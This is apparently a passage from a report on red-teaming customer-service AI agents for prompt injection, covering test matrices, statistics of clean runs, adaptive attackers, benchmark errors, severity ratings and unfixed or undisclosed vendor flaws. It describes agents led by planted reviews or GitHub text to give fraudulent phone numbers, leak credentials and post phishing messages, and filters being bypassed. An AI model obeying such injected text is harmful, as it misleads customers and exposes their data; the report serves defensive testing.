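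An automated adaptive test can try more attacks than people can, but only towards the goals it was given. Neither automated attackers nor people are consistently better at getting injections through, since the automated attackers did better in OpenAI's tests and worse in those by Nasr and colleagues. People have an advantage when the fault lies outside the model. For example, a program that only rewrote messages would probably have missed the mismatched email addresses that De Ceukelaire exploited.

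The retailer could reasonably run a fixed test suite after every change, run an adaptive test before launch and whenever it changes models, and have people test the agent when it gives the agent a new tool. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* offers criteria for choosing an outside testing company.

### A month-long test of two workplace assistants

Beede, who works for Life360, presented the month-long test at DEF CON 34 in August 2026. Of the two Slack assistants, Saturday handled IT and security requests and DevBot helped programmers. Both served employees and had no contact with customers.

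Besides the excessive permissions, the test found four problems. An assistant mixed up the participants in group Slack threads and leaked Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other employees. Access to GitHub, where programmers store code, continued after a user explicitly disconnected the service. Prompt injection led an assistant to misuse tools and reveal parts of a service account's credentials. Beede also got an assistant to post a complete phishing message in a channel that all staff could read.

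Beede attributes only the misuse of tools directly to prompt injection. The excessive permissions and the GitHub connection that wouldn't close are failures of ordinary access control, and a test that counted only obeyed instructions might have missed them. The published summary does not include the number of attempts behind each finding or what was fixed.

The finding on excessive permissions applies most directly to customer-facing agents, since the retailer's order lookup had the same fault until the retailer tied it to the logged-in account. The GitHub finding suggests checking whether the agent can still see a customer's orders after the customer logs out mid-chat. Leaked credentials would be at least as dangerous in a public chat, so the retailer should keep passwords and keys out of the context window.

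Confusion between participants is less likely in a chat with one customer, but it could occur if two people in a household share a browser or if the agent answers an email with several recipients. The phishing message has no exact equivalent because the retailer has no channel that reaches every customer, but the agent does send email from the shop's address, which customers have good reason to trust. A shop should also expect more attempts from strangers than a company would from its staff, because an employer knows who its employees are and can discipline them.

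### A test matrix for the retailer's agent

The matrix below applies to the agent with the limits from the previous section. Each cell states what the testers should confirm.

| Channel | Refund against policy | Another customer's data disclosed | Misuse of the shop's email | False advice or unsafe link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, not logged in | The refund tool rejects every call | No marked record appears in a reply | The email tool sends nothing | Replies link only to approved sites |
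| Chat, logged in as A | Each refund fits the order's owner, age and £50 total | The lookup returns only A's orders, and none after A logs out | Email goes only to A's address, which the agent can't change | Statements about refunds match the shop's policy |
| Uploaded receipt | The amount and date come from the database | B's session can't retrieve A's receipt | Text from the file does not enter an email | The answer uses only text visible on the page |
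| Product page or review | A question about a product never leads to a refund | No request to another website contains marked data | A question about a product never leads to an email | Safety advice matches the approved manual |
| Stored manual | The shop's policy overrides the manual's refund terms | Searches return no customer's files | Emails contain only approved wording | A deleted manual no longer affects answers |
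| Note in an order record | The note does not change whether an order qualifies | A note in A's order does not expose B's records | The note does not change the recipient | The agent does not present the note as shop policy |

The testers can settle many of the cells about refunds, data and email by sending requests directly to the tools, because ordinary code enforces those limits. The last column depends mostly on the model and needs many conversations. Ten scenarios for each of its six cells, each run five times, would produce 300 conversations to judge. Adding a harmless counterpart for each scenario would double that.

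In the first column, "against policy" means that the refund breaks a rule the shop can check in its database. A false claim about a broken kettle therefore does not count as a failure in any cell, but the testers should confirm that automatic refunds stop at the £2,000 daily limit and that honest customers can still reach a member of staff after that.

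## What does a test result show about the remaining risk?

Suppose the testers hold the 300 conversations planned for the last column of the retailer's matrix, and the agent never gives false advice or an unsafe link. This doesn't prove that the agent is secure. It shows only that these testers failed with these attacks in this number of attempts. A single success would have proved that the weakness exists, even if every later attempt failed.

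For some harms, such as customer A's login returning customer B's order, the retailer only needs to know whether an attack can succeed. For false advice, which no rule in the code can prevent, the retailer also needs to know how often it happens.

However, a reported success is evidence of risk only if the attack really worked. *Agentic Security (2026)* describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. It estimates that simple scorers of this kind flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 1% of attempts really succeed, only about 3% of the flagged ones are genuine. A filter's misses also need checking. *Confidently Wrong (2026)* treats a miss as only a disagreement with a label until the missed text has worked on a model.

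### The arithmetic of a clean test

If every attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that 300 in a row fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the true success rate were 1% or higher, 300 straight failures would therefore occur no more than about one time in 20. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. The true rate could be far below 1%, or zero.

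A 1% attack success rate is not low for an agent that anyone can message. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts, for example by repeating a refund request, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A test of 300 conversations with no successful attacks can't rule out a rate just below 1%, at which a persistent visitor would probably succeed.

Tighter bounds on the attack success rate require much larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a bound of 1% takes 299 trials without a successful attack, a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a bound of 0.01% takes 29,956. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models in a large contest hosted by Gray Swan, where attackers could see the whole conversation. A model with a true rate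 of 0.5% would get through a test of 300 independent attempts without a failure about 22% of the time.

Kaur nevertheless argues that clean results have some value. A clean run of 520 trials is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the same test provides very little evidence about rarer failures.

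The retailer's 300 conversations are also not independent. They consist of 60 scenarios, each run five times, and an agent that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 conversations carry roughly as much information as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 3%. If all five runs always gave the same result, the retailer would have only 60 trials and a bound of about 5%. (Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for a formal report.)

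Even the corrected bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If the testers wrote all 60 scenarios in English, for example, the result gives no upper bound on the success rate of attacks in Polish.

### An attacker who learns between attempts

Both the 1% bound and the 63% figure depend on the chance of success staying the same from one attempt to the next, so they don't apply to an attacker who learns from each refusal.

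*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much difference this makes. It used 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. In one, the defender is a support assistant that drafts replies to tickets. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's earlier replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, like a shop's agent when a visitor opens a new chat window. Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won after a given number of rounds.

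| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a different success rate, 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, probably because they later revised the rules for scoring a success. By either count, a test that stopped after one message would have found almost no successful attacks. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more.

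Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. If the attacker's chance had stayed at the first round's 0.3%, 15 independent rounds would have succeeded in about 5% of battles, less than half the actual rate. Jain and colleagues also compared two kinds of attacker on three scenarios, giving each 15 attempts per battle. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, and the one that couldn't won none of 36. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even though the samples are small.

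Memory can help the defender too. In another comparison, the attacker won 31 of 54 battles against a defender that started fresh and 17 of 54 against one that remembered the conversation. A visitor to the retailer's chat can remove that advantage by opening a new window, so testers should open new windows too.

Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the support-ticket scenario, the attacker tried to get a referral code into a drafted reply and succeeded in 30 of 45 battles (67%), compared with 11.4% overall. This is less serious than it sounds, because getting the code into a reply to the attacker's own ticket counted as a success. The defenders had no tools, and all three models are now some way behind the newest ones, so the retailer can't take its own failure rate from this study.

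More rounds of conversation help only some kinds of attack. *APort Vault (2026)*, a benchmark of agents that authorise payments, compared single messages with longer exchanges at its middle levels of difficulty. Attacks based on forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 attempts with single messages and 112 times in 2,183 with longer exchanges, while success rates for the other six kinds hardly changed. This result matters to a shop whose agent reads receipts, and it is also a reason to report each kind of attack separately.

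When attackers learn from replies, counting messages overstates the number of independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires a different tester who starts again with no shared notes. By that count, eight testers who work separately and send 200 messages each have completed eight trials, although a report could advertise 1,600 attempts.

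A few good trials can still provide a lot of evidence. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If a system withstands one such campaign, that is as much evidence of safety as passing about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a rare failure. The retailer could check whether its testers are that good by first having them attack a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. If they can't break the weakened copy, their failure to break the real one is only weak evidence that it is safe.

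### What a benchmark score can hide

Vendors often report a near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) achieved such a score with a simple defence and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. In their defence, a language model rewrites each tool's output to leave out suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 58% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83% to 74%.

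The researchers then tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They first disguised the instruction as trustworthy information, then used a model that knew about the defence to revise its attempts. These attacks raised the success rate from zero to 30%. Against another defence, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, the success rate rose from 8% to 75.5%. The original scores had mostly measured resistance to attacks with a recognisable format.

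The benchmarks also contained errors. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent could not finish the task even if it ignored the attacker. Another task counted as a failure if the right person received the right message and an extra one. Correcting these errors raised an undefended agent's score for completing tasks under attack from 61% to 72%.

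A different benchmark, Agent Security Bench, made agents look much less secure than they were. Its software added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent had not chosen it, and counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. The benchmark also gave the maximum score for usefulness to an agent that called every available tool.

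Scoring rules can affect test results as much as software errors do. In one scenario from Jain and colleagues, the main rule found no disclosure of confidential information in 45 battles, while a broader rule that searched the whole output found 24. In some of these, the output may only have repeated text the attacker had supplied. In *Beyond Instruction Override (2026)*, code checks exact values such as recipients, and a language model judges only the field that needs interpretation.

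Comparisons between models can also mislead, because a test may use attacks developed against a different model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attack messages, these worked in 67% of trials on the original model but only 12% on the others. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* advises caution because Gray Swan tested that model with an automated attacker trained against Claude models, which could make models from other companies look safer by comparison.

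A vendor's score of zero is therefore useful mainly for ruling out weak products, since a filter that fails an easy test will probably fail a hard one. Before relying on the score, the retailer should ask whether the attacker could adapt to this defence, what counted as a successful attack, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed, and how many trials were run. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both failures and trials.

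### A record that someone else can repeat

Suppose the retailer follows its clean test of 300 conversations with eight adaptive campaigns, and one succeeds. The tester has planted a product review that leads the agent to give customers the phone number of a fraudulent repair company. The limit on links doesn't help, because a phone number isn't a link. A colleague should be able to repeat this finding from the record alone:

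| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and instructions | The vendor's exact version name, the date, and version 14 of the shop's standing instructions |
| Filter | Name, version and threshold, and the score it gave the review |
| Settings | How much the model may vary its wording, how long it may reason, and the limit on its output |
| Channel | A product review, which the agent opened after a customer's question |
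| Attempts and successes | One of eight campaigns, then 12 of 50 new conversations with the same review |
| Permissions | Visitor not logged in, with no access to orders, refunds or email |
| Observed effect | The planted phone number appeared in the saved reply |

The tester would keep the review itself in a restricted file, so that developers can use it and strangers can't.

In the fifth row, the one success in eight campaigns indicates how hard the weakness is to find, but eight campaigns are too few for a useful estimate. The 12 successes in 50 conversations indicate how reliably the attack works once the weakness is found, and they suggest a success rate between 14% and 37%.

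Reports that mix up such units can be impossible to interpret. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate the share of prompts that failed but not the share of responses that did, which matters more to users.

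The record should include the model version because an update changes how the model responds to the same text. A new model may ignore the planted review but follow another that its predecessor ignored, as NIST found when it developed new attacks for an updated model. Vendors can also change a model without changing its name. Jain and colleagues requested each model by name, but their records don't establish which revision answered.

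A finding may also fail to repeat by chance, even without an update. When attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 were replayed on the same model, they worked only 44% of the time. At that rate, three independent replays would all fail about 17% of the time with no change to the system, so three failed attempts wouldn't show the retailer that a weakness had been repaired.

Test results for the refund limit stay valid for longer. If ordinary code rejects every refund above £50, a new model can't change that, so the retailer has to repeat the test only when the code or its configuration changes.

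### From a finding to a severity rating

Developers need to know which findings to deal with first. OWASP's *Risk Rating Methodology*, written for software in general, defines risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. Testers score several factors for each from 0 to 9 and average them. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. Testers then look up the combination of the two ratings in a table to find the overall risk. Cobalt, a commercial penetration-testing company, uses the same basic model in its *Severity Levels*.

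The planted review might receive these scores for likelihood:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | 3 | Some technical skill |
| Motive | 4 | A possible reward |
| Opportunity | 7 | The attacker needs an account to post a review |
| Number of possible attackers | 6 | Anyone with an account |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | Easy to see that the agent uses reviews |
| Ease of exploitation | 3 | Difficult, since seven of eight campaigns failed |
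| Public awareness | 9 | Prompt injection is public knowledge |
| Detection | 8 | The shop keeps logs but nobody reads them |

The average is 5.9, which is medium. The retailer might score business impact as 3 for financial damage, 5 for lost goodwill, 2 for regulatory breaches and 3 for privacy. These scores average 3.25, also medium, so the overall severity is medium.

A change to one score can change this rating. If the retailer decided that fraudsters stood to gain a high reward, the score for motive would rise from 4 to 9, the average likelihood to 6.5, and the severity to high. The skill factor also fits poorly here because it gives a lower score to attackers with no technical skill, although an attack that anyone can carry out is surely more likely. OWASP acknowledges years of debate about this factor and allows companies to change the weights. If the retailer keeps the individual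 scores, others can at least see which judgement decided the result.

Averaging can also hide a serious harm. A leak affecting millions of people scores 9 for privacy, but if the other three business factors get their lowest scores, the average impact is only 3.25. A retailer that considers such a leak unacceptable should state that separately rather than rely on the average.

In March 2026 OWASP published a scoring system specifically for agents, AIVSS. It starts from CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. It then adds part of the remaining distance to 10, depending on ten properties of the agent, such as whether it acts without approval and how powerful its tools are:

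AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*F* is the sum of the ten properties, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* reflects whether attackers already have a working method and is normally 0.97. *M* is 1 without effective safeguards, 0.83 with partial or untested ones, and 0.67 with strong ones that testers have validated. A flaw with a CVSS score of 5 in an agent with *F* = 5 scores 7.4, which is rated high. Untested safeguards reduce this to 6.2 and strong, validated ones to 5.0, both rated medium.

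No safeguard can reduce an AIVSS score by more than a third, a provisional limit that OWASP set because it assumes some risk always remains in an agent. That assumption is reasonable for false advice, but too pessimistic for a harm that the code makes impossible, such as an email to an address the tool cannot use. OWASP also warns against averaging scores across findings or treating small differences within one severity band as meaningful.

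### Two statements about the same agent

After these tests, the retailer could publish this:

> Independent experts attacked our support agent 300 times without success. Customers can be confident that it is secure against prompt injection.

The first sentence may be accurate, but it leaves out the campaign that succeeded. The second would be unjustified even if all eight had failed. A defensible statement for the retailer's board is longer:

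> In November 2026, outside testers attacked a copy of our agent with the model, instructions and filter listed in the appendix. The refund, order and email tools rejected every request outside their limits. None of the 300 fixed-attack conversations produced false advice. Those conversations repeated 60 scenarios, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for attacks of this kind is between about 1% and 5%. In one of eight adaptive campaigns, a planted review made the agent give out a fraudulent phone number, and the attack worked in 12 of 50 repeats. We rate this risk as medium until we change how the agent uses reviews. Dishonest customers can still get refunds of up to £50 per order, within a total of £2,000 a day. We did not test stolen accounts or languages other than English. We will repeat the conversation tests whenever we change the model, instructions or filter.

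The board can use this version to make a decision. Fraudsters could take up to £730,000 a year if they used the whole refund allowance every day and nobody intervened, so the board may want a lower limit or an alert long before losses reach that amount. The board has no comparable maximum for false advice, because the number of customers who see a planted review depends on how long it stays on the site.

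## How much of what testers find remains unfixed, and why?

The retailer still has to deal with the planted review that made its agent give out a fraudulent phone number. Many companies never complete such a repair. The penetration-testing company Cobalt reported in *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the announcement of its 2026 results, that customers had resolved only 38% of the high-risk findings in applications built on language models. No other type of application had a lower rate.

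### Cobalt's figures for two years

Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) draws on tests of language-model applications from 2022 to early 2025. Testers rated 32% of their findings serious, meaning high or critical risk, and customers resolved 21% of those. The serious share was again 32% in the 2026 report. The table adds figures from Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), and the *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) by the Cyentia Institute, which analyses Cobalt's data.

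| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious share of findings, language-model applications | 32% | 32% |
| Serious share of findings, all tests | 13% | 12% |
| Serious findings resolved, language-model applications | 21% | 38% |
| Findings resolved, APIs | Over 75% | 77% |
| Time to resolve the serious language-model findings that customers fixed | 19 days | 36 days |
| Prompt injection's share of language-model findings | 11.5% | 37.6% |

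For prompt injection in 2026, Cobalt gives a frequency of 37.6% and a severity of 34.4%. The article doesn't define severity, but it is probably the share of prompt injections that testers rated high or critical. If so, a prompt injection would be only slightly more likely to be serious than the average finding in these applications. Because prompt injections are so common, they would still make up about 40% of the serious findings.

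The article gives no counts, but they can be roughly estimated from its percentages. The smallest total that fits all the published frequencies and severities is 402 findings, which would include 151 prompt injections, 52 of them serious. The earlier report's 2024 figures fit a total of 165, with 19 prompt injections. The true totals could be multiples of these. If the 38% fix rate is based on 130 to 260 serious findings, chance could move it by six to eight percentage points in either direction. The rise from 21% is probably too large to be chance, but it may have causes other than better repairs.

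### Did the fix rate really improve?

The two reports define serious findings in the same way, and Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) compares its 38% fix rate with the previous year's 21%. But the 2026 report covers five years of tests, and Cobalt began testing language-model applications in 2022, so the two sets of findings probably overlap. The 38% is therefore not the fix rate for one year's new findings. If half of the findings in the 2026 report came from the earlier set and still had a fix rate of 21%, customers would have had to fix 55% of the new ones to bring the average to 38%. The rate could instead have risen because customers fixed older flaws.

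The age of the findings also affects these figures. A flaw reported in the last week of data collection counts as unresolved unless the customer repairs it within days. A set of recent findings will therefore show a low fix rate, and short repair times for the flaws that have been fixed. As the set ages, it includes slower repairs, so the fix rate and repair times both rise, as they did between 2025 and 2026. This could explain part of that change, and part of the gap between language-model applications and APIs, which testers have been examining for longer.

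Joe Brinkley, who directs Cobalt's security research, has another explanation for the longer repair times. He thinks companies fixed only easy flaws at first and have since moved on to harder ones that need redesign or a supplier's help. He may be right, but the comparison is unreliable because the 19-day figure in the 2025 report is a mean according to the report and a median according to Brinkley. A few very slow repairs can raise a mean a lot while hardly affecting a median.

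A better measure would be the half-life, the time customers take to fix half of their findings. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) explains that this measure includes findings that are still open. For high-risk findings, the half-life is 10 days for the best tenth of organisations and 249 days for the worst tenth, but these figures cover all kinds of software.

The kinds of flaw also changed. SQL injection was the most common finding in 2024, at 19.4%, and prompt injection's share has more than tripled since then. Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no standard repair, so this shift should have lowered the fix rate. The increase in the fix rate is therefore somewhat more impressive than it looks, unless testers just began to label more findings as prompt injection.

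### What "resolved" means, and whose flaws these are

Cobalt's *Finding States* defines a finding as "Fixed" only when testers have tried again and can't reproduce it. A customer who decides to live with the flaw can instead mark it "Accepted Risk". Cobalt's *Remediate Findings* allows this when the customer plans to handle the risk without a technical repair, for example by having staff approve each refund. If the yearly reports count only "Fixed" findings as resolved, which seems likely, some of the remaining 62% may be less dangerous than they sound.

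Some customers may also have fixed a flaw without asking for a retest. Cobalt includes free retests for six or twelve months, depending on the customer's plan, and only while the contract lasts. If a company took longer or changed testing companies, Cobalt could still list a flaw as open after it was fixed. Other flaws may be listed as fixed when they are not, since an attack that fails on retest may work again if it is reworded.

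Cobalt sells the tests it reports on, and a low fix rate gives companies a reason to buy more of them. Its customers chose to pay for a test, so they may be more careful than average. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, a third of organisations did not regularly test their AI products, so such figures would miss many flaws. The tests also covered more than customer-facing agents. The report's examples include a tutor for students and a fraud-detection system at a financial company.

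The often-quoted figure that the median organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings is a poor comparison for the 38%. The 86% covers all the software one company had tested, while the 38% appears to pool findings from many companies, so a few customers with long lists of open flaws could pull it down. The API figure is a fairer comparison, and the gap of 39 percentage points between it and the 38% is hard to explain away, even after allowing for the age of the findings.

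### Why companies leave flaws unrepaired

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, blames the low rate largely on flaws in the models themselves, which a customer's security staff often can't fix. The retailer, for example, cannot retrain its vendor's model. The 2025 report explains the speed of the few completed repairs the same way, since customers could only fix what did not depend on a supplier.

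However, SQL injection is a flaw in ordinary code, so fixing it doesn't depend on a model supplier. If half of the SQL injections found in 2024 were serious, they made up about 30% of all serious findings that year. Fixing only those would have produced a fix rate above 21%, though this comparison is approximate because the 21% covers a longer period. Either testers rated most of these flaws as minor, or customers left many of them open even though programmers have known how to fix them for decades.

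Adrian Furtuna, founder of the security company Pentest-Tools.com, thinks the main obstacle is that developers have no established way to repair these flaws. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), he says developers know how to respond to SQL injection but often not to prompt injection, and this uncertainty delays work even when everyone agrees that the flaw is serious. The non-profit Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) traces the problem to a basic limitation of current models.

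Some proposed repairs also create new weaknesses. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) uses the example of adding a second model to check the first, which gives an attacker another model to manipulate. Furtuna still recommends strict formats for tool calls, checks on the model's output, human approval for important actions, and minimal permissions. These limit what a successful injection can do, but adding them to a finished product can mean redesigning it.

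A repair may also remove something the company wants. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed prompt injections in programming agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which he had found with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. He argued that the hostile text was "context that the agent is designed to process", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The retailer has a similar difficulty with reviews, because its agent has to read what strangers wrote to tell a customer whether a kettle is noisy.

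Finally, the operator may decide that the flaw is not worth repairing. Cobalt's 2025 report describes companies that put an early launch ahead of security and accept the risk, sometimes without deliberately deciding to. Benny Lakunishok of the security company Zero Networks told CSO Online that responsibility is often divided among engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams, which slows repairs. Managers may not know how much remains unfixed. In the 2026 survey, 57% of senior executives believed that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of the security staff who do the work.

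These explanations can all be true of different findings, and no published figure shows how common each one is. Cobalt's *Findings* shows that the company's software stores accepted risks separately from flaws awaiting repair, so Cobalt could report how many unresolved findings are in each category. If most were accepted risks, the main cause would be a business decision, whereas a majority awaiting repair would strengthen the explanations from Ollmann and Furtuna.

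### Three kinds of repair

Even a finding that testers mark as fixed may have received only a narrow repair. Testers had led the AI tutor into subjects unsuitable for its students, and Cobalt recommended stricter input checks, better filtering of replies and revised instructions. Such changes can block the reported example and similar ones, but the model can still follow a hostile instruction that gets through.

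The fraud-detection system had revealed personal information, and part of the fix was to give the model only the data fields it needed. A later injection can't obtain fields that the model no longer receives.

The vendors' responses to Guan's reports show that a repair can easily look broader than it is. Google added protective instructions to its agent but left its tools unchanged. Anthropic removed one tool, which reduced its agent's permissions, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent still had far more access than a security review required. He also said the attack would still work in principle with some changes, but this is his judgement, since he did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's repair.

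Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so developers can't yet remove the cause of prompt injection in general. An operator can still remove the cause of a particular finding by keeping the hostile text away from the agent. If the retailer's agent stopped reading reviews, nothing in a review could influence it, but it could no longer use reviews to answer customers' questions about noisy kettles.

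In Cobalt's procedure, the tester who reported a finding tries it again within seven days and marks it as fixed if it no longer works. How much this shows depends on how the tester retries it. The planted review had worked in 24% of repeats, so ten independent replays would all fail about 6% of the time even if nothing had been fixed. Fifty failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in a million times, so they would be good evidence that something had changed, but would not show what.

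To find that out, the testers need to write new reviews with the same aim and test the repair without relying on the model's behaviour. The retailer might consider three repairs: adding a filter rule based on the planted review, adding a software check that blocks any phone number not on the shop's approved list, or stopping the agent from reading reviews.

| Repair | Same review again | New reviews with the same aim | Test that bypasses the model's judgement |
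|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rule | Fails | Some may succeed | The rule flags the old review but may pass a new one |
| Check on phone numbers | The agent may write the number, but the customer never receives it | The same | The check rejects every unapproved number that testers send it |
| No access to reviews | Has no effect | Have no effect | A harmless marked phrase in a review never enters the context window |

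A tester who only replayed the original review could conclude that all three repairs worked. The second column of results shows the filter rule's weakness, and the last column shows whether a repair removed the hostile text or only limited the agent's output. The phone-number check does not prevent other harms, such as dangerous advice. The testers should also ask the agent some ordinary questions to find out whether the repair has made it less useful to honest customers.

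### How vendors classify the reports

When the flaw is in a supplier's product, the supplier decides whether it counts as a vulnerability. In each of Guan's three reports, text from strangers on GitHub led an agent to reveal credentials. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed his findings. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic rated the flaw critical and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation.

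GitHub's label may be accurate, since Guan himself considers the deeper problem architectural. But such a label gives the operator no date or version for a fix. The payments are also a poor guide to severity, because the company that rated its flaw critical paid the least.

Meta was less receptive to a report about LlamaFirewall, its free filtering framework. The Turkish online retailer Trendyol had tested the framework while considering how to protect its own applications, and half of its 100 test inputs got through. Trendyol reported the results to Meta on 5 May 2025. By 3 June, Meta had closed the report as "informative" and paid no bounty, according to Cyber Security News. Companies generally use that label for reports that are useful but don't, in their view, require a fix.

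Closing a report without payment is normal. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%, according to *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). For its language models, Meta invited reports of "integral privacy or security issues", such as ways to extract training data. A filter that misses an attack does not clearly fit that description, because nobody loses data until an agent acts on the text. Meta had also warned that attackers might develop ways to get past the filter.

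Trendyol had good reason to see the matter differently, because an operator installs a filter to catch attacks and most needs to know when the filter misses one. Its 50% result was a warning to other shops with similar plans, though it isn't a general recall figure, because the testers chose inputs to probe for weaknesses. The "informative" label does not show whether Meta used the report to improve a later version.

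### Flaws without a public record

Security staff usually learn about flaws in other companies' software through an advisory (a public notice from the supplier) and a CVE number (an identifier in a shared international catalogue). Scanning tools check a company's installed software against the catalogue and list what needs updating.

Anthropic, Google and GitHub issued neither an advisory nor a CVE number for the flaws that Guan reported, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* and The Register's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. The two reports may not be independent, because The Register's relies on an exclusive interview with Guan, but anyone can check whether an advisory or CVE number exists. The claim covers three programming tools as of April 2026, so it doesn't establish how often suppliers of customer-service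 agents do the same.

The omission matters most for software that operators install and update themselves. A vendor that runs the whole service can repair the flaw for every customer at once. But companies often keep their systems on one version of a tool so that an update can't break anything. Guan told The Register that he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, he said, "those users may never know they are vulnerable". A scanner wouldn't flag the flaw either, because there would be no catalogue entry to match.

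An operator in that position can't tell which versions have the flaw, whether its own version includes the fix, or whether the supplier only blocked the reported example. It also can't search its logs for signs of the attack, because it doesn't know what to look for or when the danger began. Missing records may also help explain why prompt injection ranks so low in counts of recorded incidents.

A CVE number would not solve all of this. The CVE catalogue works well for flaws that appear in one version and disappear in another, but a model's tendency to follow planted instructions may persist to some degree in every version. Because this limitation is architectural, GitHub could hardly name a release that fixes it. An advisory could still list the permissions for operators to remove in the meantime.

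The retailer can partly make up for this by keeping its own list of open findings, including those that suppliers have declined to fix. Each entry needs the product and version, the supplier's answer, the limits now in place and the date of the last retest. Cobalt's software similarly labels flaws still open from a previous test "Carried Over", so that the next testers know to try them again.
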